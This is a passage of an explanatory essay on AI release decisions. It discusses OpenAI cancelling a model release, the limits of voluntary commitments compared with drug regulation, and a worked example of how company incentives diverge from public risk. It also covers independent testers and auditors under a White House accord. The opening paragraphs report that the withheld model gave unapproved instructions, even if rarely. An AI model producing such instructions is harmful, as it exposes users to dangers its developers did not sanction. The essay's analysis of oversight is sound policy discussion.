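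The decision shows that a company can find a serious problem in its own product and act on it, even to its own disadvantage. But the model had not failed a standard set by a regulator. Another company with the same results could have released its model, and OpenAI could reverse its decision without convincing anyone else. With a drug, the FDA would have reviewed the data itself and could have refused approval even if the company thought the results were good enough.

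OpenAI described the unapproved instructions as extremely rare. Without a rate and a confidence level, outsiders cannot tell what that means.

A single cancelled release also doesn't show how careful developers are in general. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many models with similar results were released anyway. And a decision about release doesn't settle whether the company may use the model internally, where it could still cause harm.

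A company's incentives can lead it to accept more risk than the public would. Suppose a release would earn the developer $1 billion and be worth another $1 billion to users, while a failure would do $20 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay $5 billion. The developer would profit on average if the chance of failure was below 20%, but the release would benefit society as a whole, on average, only if the chance was below 10%. Regulators may be too cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one.

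Independent testers can reduce a company's control over the evidence about its model without deciding whether the model is released. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) objects that the government's testing centre relies on voluntary agreements, and that METR depends on AI companies for access to models. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi, supports mandatory tests and audits but doubts that they would have any force. Under the White House accord, companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could report that a model had failed its tests, but the company could still release it because the accord is voluntary.
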